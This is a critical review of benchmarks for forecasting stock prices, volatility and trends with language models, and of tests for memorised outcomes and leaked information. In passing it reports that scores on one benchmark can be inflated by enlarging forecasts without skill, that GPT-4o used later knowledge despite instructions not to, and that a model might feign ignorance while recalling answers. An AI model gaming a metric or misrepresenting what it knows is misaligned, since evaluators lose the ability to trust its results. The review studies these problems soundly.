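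| Forecast | 3 days, prices only | 3 days, with events | 7 days, prices only | 7 days, with events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 2.54% | | 3.62% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.71% | 2.61% | 3.82% | 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.69% | 2.64% | 3.81% | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.68% | 2.65% | 3.79% | 3.80% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.97% | 2.70% | 4.16% | 3.90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75% | 2.87% | 3.87% | 4.03% |
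| Chronos-2 | 2.69% | | 3.93% | |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 2.91% | | 4.16% | |

Every model did worse than repeating the last price. Adding events reduced the error of most language models but made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse at both horizons. The best result, from Claude Sonnet 5 with events, was still about 3% worse at three days than repeating the last price. The results for ten commodities, including oil, gold and wheat, were similar.

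The results also include a figure labelled DLV, which appears to be the average distance between a model's forecasts and the last price. For Claude Sonnet 5 with events, it is 0.91%, against an average actual move of 2.54%, so the predicted moves were about 0.36 times as large as the real ones. Using this ratio as k, we can solve the earlier formula for forecast error, 1 + k² − 2kρ, for ρ, the correlation between predicted and actual moves. The result is approximate because the formula uses squared errors and the table gives percentage errors.

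Without events, the estimated correlations for the five language models at three days are between −0.01 and 0.03, so their departures from the last price were essentially noise. With events, the correlations rise to between 0.05 and 0.10. That is a plausible amount of skill for a model given news, but it could be luck, because the 1,380 forecasts cover 30 companies on only 46 dates and the five models were given the same events.

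If the correlation of 0.10 is real, shrinking Claude Sonnet 5's predicted moves to less than a third of their size would have minimized its error. That error would still have been only about 0.5% lower than the error from using the last price as the forecast. Tan and colleagues conclude that forecasting exact market prices is inherently infeasible. For large, heavily traded companies over a few days, that is close to right, though the evidence better supports calling such forecasts nearly useless than impossible.

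### Trend calls and confidence

Tan and colleagues are more hopeful about predicting direction. In a separate test, 16 models classified the next move in the same large companies' share prices as up, down or neutral (a change of less than 0.5%). Adding events raised one-day accuracy for 14 of the 16, typically to around 40%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Random guessing is too weak a baseline here. Tan and colleagues report that 40% of large-company moves were up, 18% neutral and 42% down, so always answering "down" would score about 42%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at one day, scoring 44% with a margin of error of 2.6 points, and the reported proportions may come from a slightly different test window. At two days the best score was 46%, but two-day moves are less often neutral, so a constant answer would also score higher.

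Events may raise accuracy simply because they make models predict a direction more often. Switching from "neutral" to a random choice between "up" and "down" raises accuracy from 18% to about 41%. In forecasts for 40 mid-sized companies over three and six months, Gemini 3.1 Flash answered "neutral" 84% of the time without events and 38% with them. Real moves over those horizons were rarely neutral, even with the neutral band widened to 5%, and about 53% of them were gains of more than 5%.

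Grok 4.20 scored 6% on the six-month forecasts without events, far below chance, probably because of such caution. Claude Opus 5 scored 60% with events and 55% without them, and was the only model to beat the 53% that always forecasting "up" would have scored at six months. The test has 234 forecasts, or about six dates per company, and the six-month periods overlap heavily. The reported margin of error of 6 points assumes independent forecasts, so it is much too narrow.

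Tan and colleagues gauged confidence by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to rate how predictable each stock was on a five-level scale, and then measured accuracy at each level.

| Confidence level | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1 day | Claude Opus 4.6, 1 day | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6 months | Claude Opus 4.6, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 35% | 34% | 38% | 41% |
| 2 | 41% | 38% | 48% | 54% |
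| 3 | 41% | 43% | 48% | 56% |
| 4 | 47% | 39% | 55% | 58% |
| 5 (highest) | 52% | 43% | 64% | 51% |

Gemini's accuracy rises at nearly every step, and the correlation between level and accuracy is 0.97 for both horizons. Claude's pattern is weaker. Tan and colleagues take the trend as evidence that models can distinguish strong signals from news that prices already reflect.

Part of the rise in accuracy with confidence could come from choosing volatile stocks. A model that guesses randomly between "up" and "down" would be right 37% of the time on a stock with 1.5% daily volatility, where about 26% of daily moves are neutral. At 4% volatility, only 10% are neutral and it would be right 45% of the time. A model that reports high confidence whenever a company has dramatic news would therefore be more accurate at higher confidence without forecasting direction. This would not fully explain Gemini's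 52% at the highest confidence level, but that score also depends on how many stocks received the rating and whether the market rose on those days.

Without events, the correlation between confidence and accuracy vanishes for the large companies but not for the mid-sized ones, although Tan and colleagues write simply that it vanishes. For the mid-sized companies, it was 0.92 at three months and 0.57 at six months for Gemini, and 0.95 and 0.83 for Claude. If confidence correlates with accuracy without any news, the models cannot be recognising news that the market has missed.

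In another check, the researchers used the known outcome to choose which events went into the prompt. For stocks that were about to fall, the forecast error dropped as the share of negative events rose. This confirms that the models follow the tone of the text, but it does not show that the tone of the available news predicts the price, because in a real forecast nobody can select the news that will turn out to be right.

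### Scores on tasks selected by outcome

The same kind of selection determines the main scores in *BETA*, the test environment that Guo and colleagues built for S&P 500 stocks. Its score combines direction and size. If the forecast return is p and the actual return is y, a forecast with the right sign scores

100 × 2 × min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|)

and any other forecast scores nothing. A forecast of +3% for a stock that gains 5% scores 75, one of +0.5% scores 18 and one of −1% scores 0. The last-value forecast always scores 0, so Guo and colleagues use a momentum rule as the baseline.

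The main test has 396 tasks that passed a "predictability" screen, which kept a task only if the evidence available on the decision date supported the move that followed. For example, if 100 companies have good news and 52 of their stocks rise while 48 fall, the screen keeps the 52 and discards the 48. A model that predicts a rise after every piece of good news is then right 52% of the time on the full set and 100% on the screened set.

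Guo and colleagues also scored all 412 candidate tasks from the last test period, 130 of which had passed the screen. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Forecaster | All 396 screened tasks | Last period, 130 screened tasks | Last period, all 412 tasks | Last period, 282 discarded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 52.4 | 28.1 | 19.3 | 15.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.0 | 36.2 | 25.3 | 20.2 |
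| GPT-5.6 | 45.5 | 38.6 | 26.6 | 21.0 |
| Momentum | 42.0 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 21.8 |

All three language models beat momentum on the 396 tasks that passed screening but lose to it on the full set of 412. In the 16 discarded tasks, the evidence was misleading or uninformative, so every forecaster scores poorly on them.

If returns follow a bell curve, a forecaster with no skill can score about 33 on average by flipping a coin for the direction and always predicting a move of about three quarters of a standard deviation. With smaller forecasts of 0.3 standard deviations, the average is about 28. Momentum, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 all score close to or below 28 on the full set. With 412 tasks, the standard error is about 1.7 points even if the tasks are independent, so the three are practically tied. GLM-5.3 is clearly worse than a coin flip with sensibly sized forecasts.

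A control experiment gives a similar number. Guo and colleagues took forecasts from a small model they had trained for the task and shuffled them among tasks with the same horizon, so that each stock received another stock's forecast. Directional accuracy fell from 72% to 51%, and the score fell from 47.0 to 28.3. The frontier models scored lower still, at 19.3 to 26.6, though the comparison is imperfect because the control used screened tasks and they were tested on unscreened ones.

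The screened tasks are useful for measuring whether a model looks for relevant evidence and interprets it in the usual way. The three frontier models got the direction right 78% to 82% of the time on these tasks. Scores also depend on search. The untrained version of the small model made a median of four tool calls and mostly looked up the stock itself. Its score rose from 23.1 to 31.2 when it was given the evidence that the trained version had gathered. To earn money, however, a model would need the separate skill of knowing when the evidence will turn out to be right.

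### Falling scores, optimism and small forecasts

Guo and colleagues identify three weaknesses in existing models. The first is that scores fall as the test approaches the present. The table compares release dates with scores on screened tasks. The scores for the first two periods are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Released | Decisions May 2025 to February 2026 | Decisions March to June 2026 |
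|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 53.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 48.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 64.3 | 28.1 |
| Momentum | | 41.8 | 42.5 |

Momentum scored the same throughout, so the market did not simply become harder to forecast. The most obvious explanation is that the models remembered the earlier outcomes. Nearly all the outcomes from the first test period were known by 1 April 2026, and all three models came out after that. GLM-5.3, the newest, had the highest score in the early periods and the lowest in the last one. This pattern does not prove recall, because a release date only gives the latest possible end of a model's training data. By comparison, the models that Guo and colleagues trained themselves, on tasks that ended in 2023, lost only two or three points between the first and last periods.

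If recall explains the early scores, then both the screen and the training data inflated the 52.4, 48.0 and 45.5 on all screened tasks. Using the full set of 412 tasks removes the screen's effect and reduces that of the training data.

The second weakness is a bias toward predicting gains. The three frontier models predicted gains on 69% to 70% of tasks, while only 51% of returns were positive. GPT-4o showed the same bias in the price-only tests by Chen and colleagues. The bias does little harm when gains and losses are about equally common, and it cannot explain the falling scores. The share of gains dropped from 55% in the first period to 49% in the last, which would lower the directional accuracy of a model that predicts gains 70% of the time by only about two points.

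The third weakness is that the predicted moves are "too small", typically 0.37 to 0.44 times the size of the actual moves. Whether this is a fault depends on the scoring metric, and by squared error the forecasts are probably too large. At 0.4 times the size of actual moves, they would beat using the last price as the forecast only if their correlation with actual moves were above 0.2, which would be extraordinarily high for stock returns.

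A model can raise its score in *BETA* by making larger forecasts, without learning anything about the stock. Guo and colleagues multiplied all the untrained small model's forecasts by a constant, which leaves every predicted direction unchanged. Its score rose from 24.0 to 31.6, and to 34.2 with a separate constant for each horizon. Full training raised it to 47.0, and about 85% of that improvement came from the size of the forecasts rather than their direction. The trained models' typical forecast was about 0.8 times as large as the actual move, and forecasts that large would give a very poor RMSE on unscreened tasks.

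### One company can decide a ranking

The benchmarks so far cover large, closely followed companies. Analysts pay less attention to smaller ones, so public information might take longer to affect their prices. *MacroLens* (Trirat, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,416 smaller US stocks and supplies prices, accounting data, economic statistics, news and company filings. In one task, models forecast share prices up to 252 trading days (about a year) ahead, in a test period that starts in September 2024. The table gives some of the results, with errors in dollars.

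| Method | Mean squared error (95% interval) | MAE | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 628,438 (3,946 to 1.88 million) | 41.92 | 0.3% |
| Random forest | 57,086 (1,836 to 157,224) | 19.22 | 60.3% |
| iTransformer | 588,027 (3,880 to 1.76 million) | 40.79 | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 133,037 (16,095 to 347,615) | 39.16 | 49.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 386,440 (5,464 to 1.14 million) | 38.60 | 49.7% |
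| Qwen 3.5 | 2.12 million (5,717 to 6.41 million) | 65.74 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.71 million (5,105 to 11.3 million) | 76.36 | 47.3% |

The random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, has the lowest error here. GPT-5.1's error is about 65 times as large, but the intervals all overlap, and Trirat and colleagues report that a single forecast accounts for 99.6% of GPT-5.1's squared error. With 1,000 test cases, that forecast must have been off by about $61,000. Few small companies have shares that expensive, so the likely cause is a reverse split. When a company merges, say, 100 old shares into one, data providers multiply all the earlier prices by 100.

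The intervals suggest that the same problem affects the other methods. Trirat and colleagues calculate them by repeatedly drawing companies at random with replacement, so any particular company would be missing from about a third of draws and would rarely appear more than three times in one. For both GPT-5.1 and the last value, the upper limit is three times the average error, as expected when one company contributes nearly the whole error.

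That case alone would account for about $61 of GPT-5.1's MAE of $76. If one company also dominates the last-value forecast's error, it accounts for about $25 of that forecast's MAE of $42. On the remaining cases, GPT-5.1 and the last-value forecast would have almost equal MAEs of $16 and $17. Clipping the largest errors reduces GPT-5.1's mean squared error from 3.71 million to 3,504.

The ranking changes on measures that adjust for each stock's scale. On MASE, the last-value forecast scores 33.4 and the random forest 34.9. Only iTransformer, at 32.6, beats the last-value forecast. The five zero-shot language models score between 50.7 and 140.3. A claim that random forests lead long-horizon price forecasting therefore depends on a metric where one or two companies can determine the ranking.

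The random forest had a directional accuracy of 60.33%, and three quite different neural networks scored 60.32%, 60.32% and 60.29%. Forecasters with real but imperfect skill would make different mistakes, so their scores would rarely be this close. The simplest explanation is that all four predicted the same direction nearly every time, and that prices moved that way in about 60.3% of cases. If so, their accuracy is not a sign of skill, and the language models, at 42% to 50%, did worse than a constant answer. The last-value forecast scored 0.3% because the price was exactly unchanged in that share of cases.

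Another *MacroLens* task gives the model an economic event, such as a rise in interest rates, and asks for a stock's return over the following 63 days. Eight methods, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, had average errors between 20.8 and 21.3 percentage points. EXAONE 4.5, an open model, gave no readable answer on 91% of events, and the scoring program counted each of these as a forecast of zero return. Its average error was 22.4 points, only 1.6 more than the best method's, so predicting no change for almost every event was nearly as accurate as the best method.

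Scoring missing answers as zero also explains EXAONE 4.5's implausibly low directional accuracy of 4.7%. The model answered for only 9.3% of events, and its accuracy on those was about 51%. Qwen 3.5 failed to answer two thirds of the time, and its accuracy on the rest was 46%.

Trirat and colleagues also tested whether extra information helps GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, starting with price data and then adding accounting figures, economic statistics, counts of recent disclosures and finally an excerpt from a company filing. Accounting figures greatly improved estimates of what a company is worth. Disclosure counts and filing text gave no consistent gain on any of the four tasks. The researchers attribute this to a lack of signal in the added data, since a gradient-boosted tree model did not improve either. That argument works for the economic statistics and disclosure counts, but not for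 the filings, because the tree model cannot read text.

### Earnings calls

*MM-FinEval* gives models the slides or audio of an earnings call along with the transcript. The correlations between forecasts and actual values are more informative than the directional accuracies, which are misleading. No model had a useful correlation for abnormal stock returns, but for volatility over the seven days after the call, Shu and colleagues found correlations of 0.44 for GPT-5.4 and 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.8.

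This gap between returns and volatility is normal in markets, and a model can produce it without understanding much of the call. A model that had learned from its training data which companies are usually volatile, and that markets were turbulent in March 2020, would have a positive correlation without the transcript. The calls date from 2019 to 2022, long before these models appeared, so the outcomes may also be in their training data.

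A model's forecasts can correlate well with actual volatility and still have large errors. GPT-5.4's average error on seven-day volatility was 2.5 percentage points, although the average volatility was only 2.0%. Forecasts that are too low cannot miss by more than the actual value, so GPT-5.4 must often have predicted far too much volatility. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, had the lowest errors, at 0.87, 0.85 and 0.86 points for 7, 15 and 30 days. If volatilities follow a lognormal distribution with the reported mean and spread, a forecaster who answered 2% every time would have nearly the same average errors, about 0.87, 0.85 and 0.85 points.

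Shu and colleagues instead conclude that Gemma succeeds because it processes text, images and audio together, and the three inputs provide complementary signals. But the study compares Gemma with other models that receive two inputs, not with Gemma after removing one of its inputs. A model whose forecasts stay near a typical value will have a low error whatever inputs it receives.

They also found that correlations for volatility drop sharply at 30 days, which they attribute to information from the call becoming less useful over time. But the same drop occurs for volatility in the 30 days before the call, where that explanation cannot apply. More likely, some answers were far off. Claude Opus 4.8's average error was 1.2 points for volatility over the 15 days before the call and 6.0 points for the 30 days before it. A few answers in the wrong unit, such as 2 instead of 0.02, would cause this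 jump and greatly weaken the correlation.

### Quarterly prices from company reports

*Don't Model the Price, Model the Investors* (Koa, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of S&P 500 share prices one quarter ahead. The models received the last quarter's daily prices and trading volumes, along with the section of the latest company report in which managers discuss results. The study includes a last-value baseline and seven small, open zero-shot models, four of which other groups had adapted to finance. The last column shows the average share price in each model's test sample, calculated by dividing the MAE by the WAPE.

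| Forecast | MAPE | WAPE | MAE | Implied average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 11.02% | 11.43% | $23.50 | $206 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.71% | 10.96% | $22.54 | $206 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.59% | 12.01% | $24.09 | $201 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.50% | 12.10% | $22.11 | $183 |
| Llama-Fin | 12.54% | 11.72% | $22.88 | $195 |
| Qwen-Open-Finance | 13.08% | 12.20% | $21.82 | $179 |
| Fin-R1 | 13.30% | 12.56% | $21.97 | $175 |
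| Fino1 | 13.84% | 12.71% | $25.88 | $204 |

The last-value forecast beats six of the seven models on MAPE and on WAPE, but only two on MAE. WAPE and MAE would rank the models identically if all the forecasts covered the same stocks and dates. The average prices implied by the two metrics differ by up to $31 between models, so the samples were probably different. Missing answers are the most likely reason. If Fin-R1 more often failed to give a readable price for expensive stocks, its average error in dollars would fall even though its forecasts were worse in percentage terms.

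Qwen2.5 is the exception. Its implied price equals that of the last-value forecast, and its MAPE is about 3% lower. This may be skill, but there are two simpler explanations. Large US companies mostly gained value over the decade the data cover, which favours any forecast with some upward drift, and the study has no drift baseline. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the model may have seen many of the prices in training.

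Koa and colleagues use this comparison to argue for a different method, in which models imitate the buying decisions of banks, pension funds and other investors, and a formula converts total demand into a price. Zero-shot prompts for these roles did poorly, with a MAPE of 69%. After extensive training, the method reached 10.03%, which is 9% below the last-value forecast's error. Ordinary fine-tuning for price forecasting improved most models, but their MAPEs of 10.65% to 11.72% were still close to that of the last-value forecast.

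## Tests for memorised outcomes and leaked information

Zero-shot tests nearly always use past data, so the outcome has already happened when the model is tested. A good score can therefore come from look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had on the forecast date. The falling scores of frontier models in *BETA* are probably an example.

The model's weights may hold the outcome if its training text covers the period after the forecast date.

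A search tool can also supply the outcome, by returning a page that someone wrote or updated after the forecast date.

The researcher's data set can also include information from after the forecast date. Statisticians revise economic figures such as GDP growth after first publishing them, so today's figure may differ from the one available at the time. A list of today's index members leaves out companies that failed or shrank. Suppose 100 companies gained 5% on average, and ten of them lost 60% each and left the index. The other 90 gained 12.2% on average, so a backtest that picks among the survivors at random overstates the return by about seven percentage points. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a paper on filtering memorised trading signals, cites a framework called FINSABER. FINSABER's developers found that much of the excess return from language models vanished once they controlled for this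 survivorship bias and for look-ahead bias.

Prices adjusted for share splits also leak a little information about the future. Nvidia's shares traded at around $20 to $30 in 2015, but data providers now list those prices at less than a dollar because of two later splits. A price of $0.60 for a large company strongly suggests that its shares later rose a great deal.

### What GPT-4o recalls

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested recall in *The Memorization Problem* by asking GPT-4o, whose stated knowledge cutoff is October 2023, for the closing level of a stock index on a given date, with no other information. They then repeated the question with the two previous closing levels in the prompt.

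| Index and prompt | MAPE before cutoff | MAPE after cutoff | Direction right before | Direction right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, date only | 0.61% | 16.87% | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| S&P 500, with two previous closes | 0.50% | 0.64% | 80.8% | 54.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite, date only | 1.80% | 20.48% | 69.4% | 44.0% |
| Nasdaq Composite, with two previous closes | 1.06% | 0.92% | 68.6% | 51.9% |

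Given only a date, GPT-4o estimated the level of the S&P 500 with an average error of 0.61% over 8,488 trading days from 1990 to September 2023. After that, nearly all its estimates were too low, and its average error was close to that of repeating the September 2023 level every time.

Prompts that include previous closes look more like a real forecasting test, but the error on them shows little sign of memorisation. On the S&P 500, MAPE after the cutoff was 0.64%, about what a last-value forecast scores when daily volatility is 0.8%. On the Nasdaq, it was lower after the cutoff than before. A study that reported only MAPE could conclude that GPT-4o forecasts equally well in both periods. Memorisation is clearer in the directional accuracy, which fell from 81% of days before the cutoff to 54% after it, probably no better than always answering "up" in a strong market.

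GPT-4o's recall varied more for single stocks, with an average error in month-end prices of 0.37% for Meta, 27% for Microsoft and 36% for Apple. Share splits are a likelier cause of the large errors than the one Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest, which is that older data are more diluted in the training text. The recalled prices for Microsoft and Apple were almost always too low, which would happen if GPT-4o gave split-adjusted prices and the reference data held the original ones. Meta did not split its shares during the test period.

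Error also varied with company size, averaging 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth between 2014 and the cutoff. The famous companies that most benchmarks use are therefore the riskiest ones to test on old data. With two previous prices in the prompt, GPT-4o got the direction right 72% to 76% of the time in every size group, even after the cutoff. Recall cannot explain that, and forecasting skill that high would be extraordinary, so the study probably measures direction incorrectly for these stocks.

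News can reveal the date even if the prompt omits it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, without the date. It named the right year 98% of the time and the exact date 47% of the time. They also asked it for the S&P 500's level on the next trading day, and report average errors of 0.01% before the cutoff and 0.22% after it. The table probably mislabels fractions as percentages, because GPT-4o misdated headlines from after the cutoff by more than a year on average, which makes an error of 0.22% implausible. Errors of 1% and 22% would fit the other results.

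### Instructions to ignore later knowledge

Many researchers add instructions such as "use only information from before 2010", but these do not reliably stop a model from using later information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 31 December 2015 and asked for daily S&P 500 levels from 2009 to 2023. The average error was 0.05% for dates before the artificial cutoff and 0.03% for dates after it, where GPT-4o got the direction right 98% of the time. In another version, telling it to ignore everything after the previous day reduced directional accuracy over the period since 1990 from 81% to 70%, which is still far too high for a real forecast.

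Stronger wording has more effect, but the results are hard to interpret. The researchers asked GPT-4o for GDP growth under an artificial cutoff of December 2010 and checked whether it put each quarter on the right side of 2.5%. With the cutoff instruction only in the system message, the standing text that precedes the user's question, it was right for 98% of quarters after the cutoff. With the instruction in the user's message too, it declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right for 69% of the other 13.

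Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no such result can show whether a model is forecasting or recalling the outcome. Researchers want to know what the model would have forecast if its training had stopped on the forecast date, but they can observe only the fully trained model. An accurate answer could come from skill or memory, while an inaccurate one could mean that the model lacks the information or that it is imitating ignorance while its weights still hold the answer. Fine-tuning a model to forget has the same problem unless someone can inspect what changed inside it.

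The proof shows that certainty is impossible without further assumptions, but not that memory distorts every task by much. Later events don't change a text's word count or the company names in it, but they can affect how a model judges its tone. A model whose training text covers the 2008 crash may rate a cheerful housing article from 2007 as bad news. Headline classification is therefore vulnerable even though it doesn't involve asking the model for a price.

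### The Lookahead Propensity test

Researchers who cannot stop a model from using memorised outcomes can still check whether it forecasts better where its memory is stronger. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) builds a test on this idea and applies it to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a stated cutoff of December 2023. The data are 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 US companies from 2012 to 2023.

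1. For each headline, ask the model whether the company's stock closed up or down on the next trading day. Give only the company's name, its ticker and the date, and allow the answers "up", "down" and "unknown".
2. Read the probability that the model assigns to each of the three words before it produces one. Add the probabilities of "up" and "down". The sum is the Lookahead Propensity, or LAP. A value near 1 means the model commits to a direction, and a value near 0 means it abstains.
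3. Check that the recalled direction predicts the actual return. If it does, the model has stored something about the outcomes.
4. In a separate prompt, show the model the headline and ask whether it is good, neutral or bad for the stock. Score the answers +1, 0 and −1.
5. Regress the next day's return on this score, on LAP and on the product of the two. A positive coefficient on the product means that the headline score works better where LAP is high, which suggests that memory is leaking into the forecast.

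An earlier version measured how familiar the model was with the prompt's text. The current version comes closer to testing whether the model memorised the outcome, since its training data can include a headline without including what the stock did next.

Kodak is the researchers' clearest example. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the name, ticker and date, Llama assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. It also classified the headline as good news with full confidence, but the headline reported that Kodak's shares had already tripled, so a person reading it that evening might have agreed.

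Across all the headlines, a one-step rise in the score, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a 0.21 percentage point higher next-day return. With LAP in the regression, the effect was 0.14 points where LAP was 0 and 0.30 where LAP was 1. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP added 0.067 points, or 32% of the average effect. In a second application, Llama predicted companies' capital spending two quarters ahead from earnings-call transcripts, and the same rise in LAP added 12%.

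LAP measures how willing the model is to name a direction. Kodak is an exceptional case, since Llama's confident recall was often wrong. In the half of the sample with higher LAP, returns were only 0.31 percentage points higher when Llama was certain it recalled a rise than when it recalled nothing. Daily returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3%, so a typical move was around 3%, and a 0.31-point gain implies that confident recall got the direction right about 55% of the time.

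Volatility could also explain the positive coefficient. LAP averaged 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. When all moves are larger, a correct "good" label goes with a larger gain, so the headline score could have a bigger effect in high-LAP periods even without memorisation. Gao and colleagues point out that the coefficient on the product loses significance in 2024, after the cutoff. That check has little power because LAP never exceeded 0.0001 in 2024, which left almost no variation for estimating an effect. The test takes little compute and works on any model that reveals its word probabilities, but a positive result is better read as a warning than as a measure of the bias.

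### Matched periods, larger models and coarser data

Another approach compares a model's results before and after its cutoff in similar markets. For *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) chose April to September 2021 and July to December 2024, when holding equal amounts of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla returned 25.3% and 24.8%. Language models reallocated money among these stocks once a month through AI Hedge Fund, an open-source program. In this program, specialised model-driven agents each produce trading signals, a risk manager sets position limits and a portfolio manager combines the signals into an allocation. The table gives each strategy's return minus the return from holding the stocks, in percentage points.

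| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, cutoff January 2020 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Momentum | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Mean reversion | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The three standard models lost most or all of their advantage, while Pitinf-Large, a commercial model whose training data end before both periods, did not. Memorised outcomes would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Each model made only about six decisions per period, on five stocks that tend to move together. A strategy with random weights also lost 10.3 points between the periods, so the markets differed more than the matching returns suggest. DeepSeek 3.2's stated cutoff of July 2024 falls within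 the first month of the later period.

Benhenda concludes that performance drops more for larger standard models because they memorise more. The results for the two Llama models do not support this. The larger one gained more in 2021, as expected if it had memorised more, but it also did better in 2024, and its performance dropped less between the two periods.

Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza (2025) provide better evidence on size in *AI's predictable memory in financial analysis*. They prompted models for past stock returns without any context and found that the bias depends on model size, data frequency and level of aggregation, and was negligible for smaller models and for finer-grained data. This makes sense, because many web pages give the S&P 500's return for 2019 and few give a mid-sized company's return on a particular day. It also fits the gap between GPT-4o's 81% accuracy on the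 daily direction of the S&P 500 and the roughly 55% implied by Llama's results on single stocks. Still, models can memorise daily data if the series is famous enough, as GPT-4o's errors of 0.03% to 0.05% on recent index levels show.

*LEAF* compares forecasts of stock trends from January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' cutoffs, with forecasts from the benchmark's recent test period. It reports an average relative gain of 147% on the older data, although its introduction gives the figure as "up to 147%". If the figure refers to accuracy, it cannot be typical of the one-day forecasts, because models scored around 40% on recent data and a 147% gain would raise that to 99%. It fits better with the forecasts over several months, where some models scored below 30%. Part of the gain may also reflect a different mix of rises and falls, since stocks mostly rose during the older period and models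 tend to predict rises.

A neater design compares two models on the same market. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) does this for currency forecasts, comparing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 in the period after GPT-3.5's training data end, which GPT-4o's data partly cover. If GPT-4o's lead grows in that period, memory is a likely reason. General ability cannot fully explain the growth, because GPT-4o was already the stronger model. The study also builds a benchmark portfolio purely from the currency returns that the model recalls, and counts only returns beyond this benchmark as skill.

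### Leaks through search

Search tools can expose a model to outcomes it has not memorised. *LEAF*'s search agent, for example, gathers its news after the event. Tan and colleagues asked 47 specialists in fields such as finance, energy and meteorology to audit a sample of 500 items. Before *LEAF*'s two checking agents filtered the items, 43 (8.6%) contained information from after their stated date, and the search agent had the right publication date for only 61%. After filtering, 8 items (1.6%) contained later information, and 81% of dates were correct.

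A single leak can decide a forecast. In one test, a model had to forecast which national leader would be the first to lose power in 2025, using only information up to 17 June. It gave Shigeru Ishiba, Japan's prime minister, a 92% chance because an item dated 13 June included the later news that he had resigned in September and that a prediction market had settled on him. Without that item, the model gave him a 0% chance.

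Most of the eight remaining leaks were trivial. One was an attendance figure from a press release issued a day later, and five were early by one day. The most serious for markets revealed, 24 days early, that the US government had approved sales of certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China. None of the eight came from a stock-forecasting task.

The 1.6% is a rate per item, and a forecast can use many items, so the share of forecasts containing a leak could be higher. *LEAF*'s published example for Broadcom lists 80 events. If each had an independent 1.6% chance of leaking, 72% of such prompts would contain at least one leak. The real figure for stocks is probably lower, and most leaks would not move a forecast.

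### Why a cutoff date does not settle the matter

Testing only on dates after a model's training cutoff should prevent it from recalling outcomes, but the cutoff itself is uncertain. Given undated headlines, GPT-4o named the exact date for 7.9% of days after its cutoff, or about a month of front pages. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe this as essentially random guessing, but a random guess among more than 400 days would be right less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o's training text may run some weeks past the start of October 2023, the cutoff the researchers used. Headlines about elections or holidays may also have revealed some dates.

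Recall can also decline long before the stated cutoff. The conference slides *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) report that Llama's average LAP fell from 0.88 in 2020 to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023, although its cutoff is December 2023. This is probably because articles about an event keep appearing for years, so the training data contains less text about recent months.

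The low figure for 2023 does not prove that the year is safe to test on, because a test with one prompt can miss outcomes the model has memorised. When the prompt included the two previous prices, accuracy on the direction of Apple's monthly moves before the cutoff rose from 73% to 84%, while accuracy after the cutoff was 56%. The added prices seem to have helped the model recall outcomes that it did not recall from the question alone.

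Downloadable weights cannot contain information from after their release date, but search tools or the data set may still leak it. The release date is a weaker guide for models that run on a developer's servers, because the developer can update them later. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sensibly used a dated version of GPT-4o that does not change.

When the forecast horizon is long, a model's training text can extend past the forecast date even if the outcome falls after the training cutoff. Gao and colleagues wanted to predict spending in 2024, so they tested earnings calls from as early as the third quarter of 2023. Llama could not have memorised the 2024 figures, but its training text may have covered what happened to the companies between the calls and December 2023. A test fully free of leaked information needs both the forecast date and the outcome to fall after the cutoff.

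### What the remedies cost

**Post-cutoff tests** are simple, but for a recent model they leave only a few months of data. Many researchers therefore publish a long backtest and add a short post-cutoff sample as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check is nearly useless when the later sample is small. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%, but memorisation raises it to 60% on 1,000 forecasts before its cutoff. With 100 forecasts after the cutoff, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so a significance test would miss the ten-point drop about half the time, and the researcher would report no evidence of memorisation. If the later sample is large enough to be informative, it should be the main result.

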